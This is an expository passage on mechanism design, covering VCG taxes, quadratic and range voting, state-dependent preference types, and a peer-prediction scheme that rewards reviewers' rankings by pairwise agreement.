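Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2018), in *Sequential mechanism design*, give a short proof that honesty is dominant. A person's utility is the value of the decision to them minus the tax, which equals

$$v_i(d^*)+\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(d^*)\;-\;\max_d\sum_{j\ne i}v_j(d),$$

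where $v_i$ is now their true value. They cannot affect the last term, because it contains only the others' reports. So they want the decision that maximizes the sum of the first two terms, and the mechanism chooses exactly that decision if they report honestly.

Suppose Hana and Ivo must choose one of three sites for a bridge:

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hana** | 10 | 9 | 0 |
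| **Ivo** | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| **Total** | 10 | 13 | 6 |

The mechanism chooses B. Without Hana, Ivo would have had C, which is worth 2 more to him than B, so she pays 2. Without Ivo, Hana would have had A, which is worth 1 more to her than B, so he pays 1. But if Hana's values were 10, 1 and 0, the totals would be 10, 5 and 6, so the mechanism would choose A and she would pay 6. The mechanism is cardinal because the choice and her payment change even though her ranking of the sites stays the same.

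This is consistent with the earlier result that a strategy-proof rule without chance cannot respond to strength of preference, because an outcome now includes a payment. With values of 10, 9 and 0, Hana would rather have B and pay 2, which leaves her with 7, than have A and pay 6, which leaves her with 4. With values of 10, 1 and 0, she would rather have A and pay 6. Her ranking of site-and-payment pairs therefore changes even though her ranking of the sites does not.

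A complete ranking of those pairs would reveal her values, apart from a constant that affects neither the decision nor anyone's tax. If she is indifferent between B for free and A for a payment of 1, then A is worth 1 more to her than B. A money bid is therefore cardinal information about the sites but ordinal about the pairs. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem still does not apply, because it assumes that every ranking is possible, and nobody here would prefer to pay more for the same site.

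A false report can also do as well as a truthful one. Apt and Estévez-Fernández study what happens when people report in turn. If Ivo hears Hana's report first, he can claim that B is worth 6 to him when it is really worth 4. The mechanism still chooses B and he still pays 1, but Hana's tax falls from 2 to 0.

### Paying for votes and shares

In *quadratic voting*, people buy votes with credits, and $x$ votes cost $x^2$ credits. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, argue that this price rule leads to the best collective decision if people value votes in proportion to what changing the outcome is worth to them. To see how it works, suppose a voter would give $v$ credits for their side to win, and each vote they buy raises its chance of winning by $p$. They expect to gain

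$$pvx-x^2,$$

which is highest at $x = pv/2$. If $p$ is 1 percent, a voter who values the result at 400 credits buys two votes for 4 credits, and one who values it at 800 buys four votes for 16. Twice the stake produces twice the votes. At a flat price of one credit per vote, both would buy as many as they could.

The number of votes a person buys is cardinal information about the alternatives, but it also depends on $p$, their belief about how other people will vote. A map from utilities to truthful purchases would therefore need either that belief as another input or an agreed rate for converting strength of preference into votes.

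Range voting has no such price. Suppose an honest voter gives their favourite a 10, their least favourite a 0, and everything else a score in proportion to its utility. A voter with utilities of 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C then submits those numbers as scores. If the other voters' scores add up to 50 for A, 52 for B and 10 for C, B beats A by 61 to 60. The voter does better by giving B a 0, because A then wins by 60 to 52.

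These honest scores depend on utilities, but a ranking of lotteries is enough to find them. The same is true of the utilities that people report to the market for probability shares. In Ehlers and colleagues' terms, such a report can be vNM-ordinal without being strongly ordinal.

Whether a mechanism is ordinal depends on what people are ranking. If they can rank every lottery over every combination of outcome and payment, all the mechanisms in the table are ordinal, at least for people who maximize expected utility and have known beliefs, and the term no longer distinguishes between them. In the table, "ordinal" refers only to rankings of the candidates, objects or decisions themselves.

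### One ranking for each state

When preferences vary with the state of the world, an ordinal type contains a separate ranking for each state. There are $m!$ strict rankings of $m$ alternatives, so with $k$ states the number of types is

$$(m!)^k.$$

With two alternatives and two states, there are four types: landlords, tenants, friendly voters and unfriendly voters. A friendly or unfriendly voter wants the same decision in both states.

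The number of types grows quickly. Three alternatives and two states give 36 types, and two alternatives with ten states give 1,024. Restricting preferences can make the list manageable. If the ten states are levels of quality and each voter's preference switches at most once, from Reject to Accept as quality rises, only 11 types remain, and a voter can report theirs by naming the switching point.

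A voter's sincere vote depends on how much they care about one state compared with another, but no type shows this, however many types there are.

Voters could reveal some of that information by ranking all four combinations of state and decision, instead of ranking Accept and Reject within each state. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* assumes that friendly voters like hiring a good candidate best, then hiring a bad one, then rejecting a bad one, then rejecting a good one. Because the two decisions about a good candidate are at the ends of this ranking, friendly voters must care more about the decision when the candidate is good, though the ranking does not show how much more. The assumption that they care more in this state is what keeps them from forming a coalition with unfriendly voters.

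### Rankings as evidence

People also submit rankings to report evidence rather than their own preferences. A conference may ask reviewers to rank papers by quality, and an AI developer may ask people to rank a language model's answers. The truthfulness of such a ranking depends on the person's signal.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reward such reports when nobody can check them. Its "target function" turns a reviewer's signal into the truthful report. The function resembles Deng and colleagues' map but does not take the reviewer's type as an input. The signal may contain much more information than the report. For example, a reviewer may have a detailed estimate of each paper's quality but submit only a ranking of the papers.

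Chen and colleagues use "ordinal" differently, to mean that the report is a ranking instead of a set of scores. If reviewers submitted numerical estimates, the report would not be ordinal in this sense. It would still be ordinal in Deng and colleagues' sense, because an honest estimate of a paper's quality does not depend on the reviewer's utility function.

The scoring rule compares each reviewer with the others, one pair of papers at a time. A reviewer gains a point whenever a colleague puts the two papers in the same order and loses a point whenever the colleague puts them in the opposite order. With $M$ papers, the score against one colleague is

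$$\binom{M}{2}-2d,$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs that the two reviewers order differently, known as the *Kendall tau distance*.

Rewarding agreement often encourages people to hide unusual opinions. Suppose 90 percent of papers are acceptable and each reviewer judges a paper correctly 80 percent of the time. A reviewer who thinks a paper is weak should still see about a 62 percent chance that a colleague will call it acceptable. If reviewers were rewarded for giving the same verdict, "acceptable" or "weak", this reviewer would do better to lie and report "acceptable".

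Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem if neither order is more likely before anyone reads the papers. Suppose reviewers order a pair correctly 80 percent of the time. Two of them then agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A reviewer earns an average of 0.36 points for an honest comparison and loses an average of 0.36 for a false one.

The general theorem requires that the items be interchangeable before the reviewers evaluate them, that the reviewers' errors not depend on how the items are labelled, and that evidence putting two items in their true order be more likely than the same evidence with those items swapped. Reviewers may differ in accuracy. Two standard ranking models meet these conditions: the Thurstone model, in which reviewers see each item's quality with random noise, and the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong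 order.

Under these conditions, if the other reviewers are honest, an honest ranking gives a distribution of scores that stochastically dominates the distribution from any other ranking. To prove this, Chen and colleagues start from a false ranking and correct it by swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one comparison and changes the score by $2L$, where $L$ is the number of other reviewers who agree with the corrected order minus the number who disagree. Any positive value of $L$ is at least as likely as the corresponding negative value, so each swap gives a distribution at least as good as the one before. Honesty is therefore best for anyone who prefers higher scores, including a reviewer who dislikes risk or only wants to reach the threshold for a bonus.

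This does not make honesty a dominant strategy, because the others might lie. If all the reviewers ranked the papers alphabetically, they would agree perfectly and earn the highest possible score. Chen and colleagues propose showing each reviewer the papers under shuffled labels, so that the reviewers have no common order to copy. If reviewers can then use only strategies that ignore the labels, and every signal is possible in every state, no combination of strategies has a higher expected score than everyone reporting honestly. The only other combination with an equal expected score is everyone reversing their ranking.

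The simulations had 25 reviewers rank 30 items, with 600 trials each for the Thurstone and Mallows models. Honest reviewers' scores were higher across the whole distribution than those of a reviewer who submitted a random ranking while the rest were honest. Once there were many items, the score also responded more strongly to small losses of accuracy, relative to its random variation, than the other scoring methods tested, of which there were six in the Thurstone model and two in the Mallows model.

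The researchers then used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi. These generally scored higher than random rankings, though not at every point in the distribution, and average scores fell as the researchers scrambled a ranking further. The sushi data are a severe test because the theorem treats rankings as noisy evidence about a common order, whereas these rankings record people's tastes. Two people who disagree may both be reporting accurately.

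Chen and colleagues also warn that reviewers could coordinate on something easier to see than quality, such as the authors' institutions. Shuffling labels does not help if that information is visible in the papers. The theorem assumes that reviewers care only about their scores, but a reviewer who wants a friend's paper accepted may give up a few points to rank it first.
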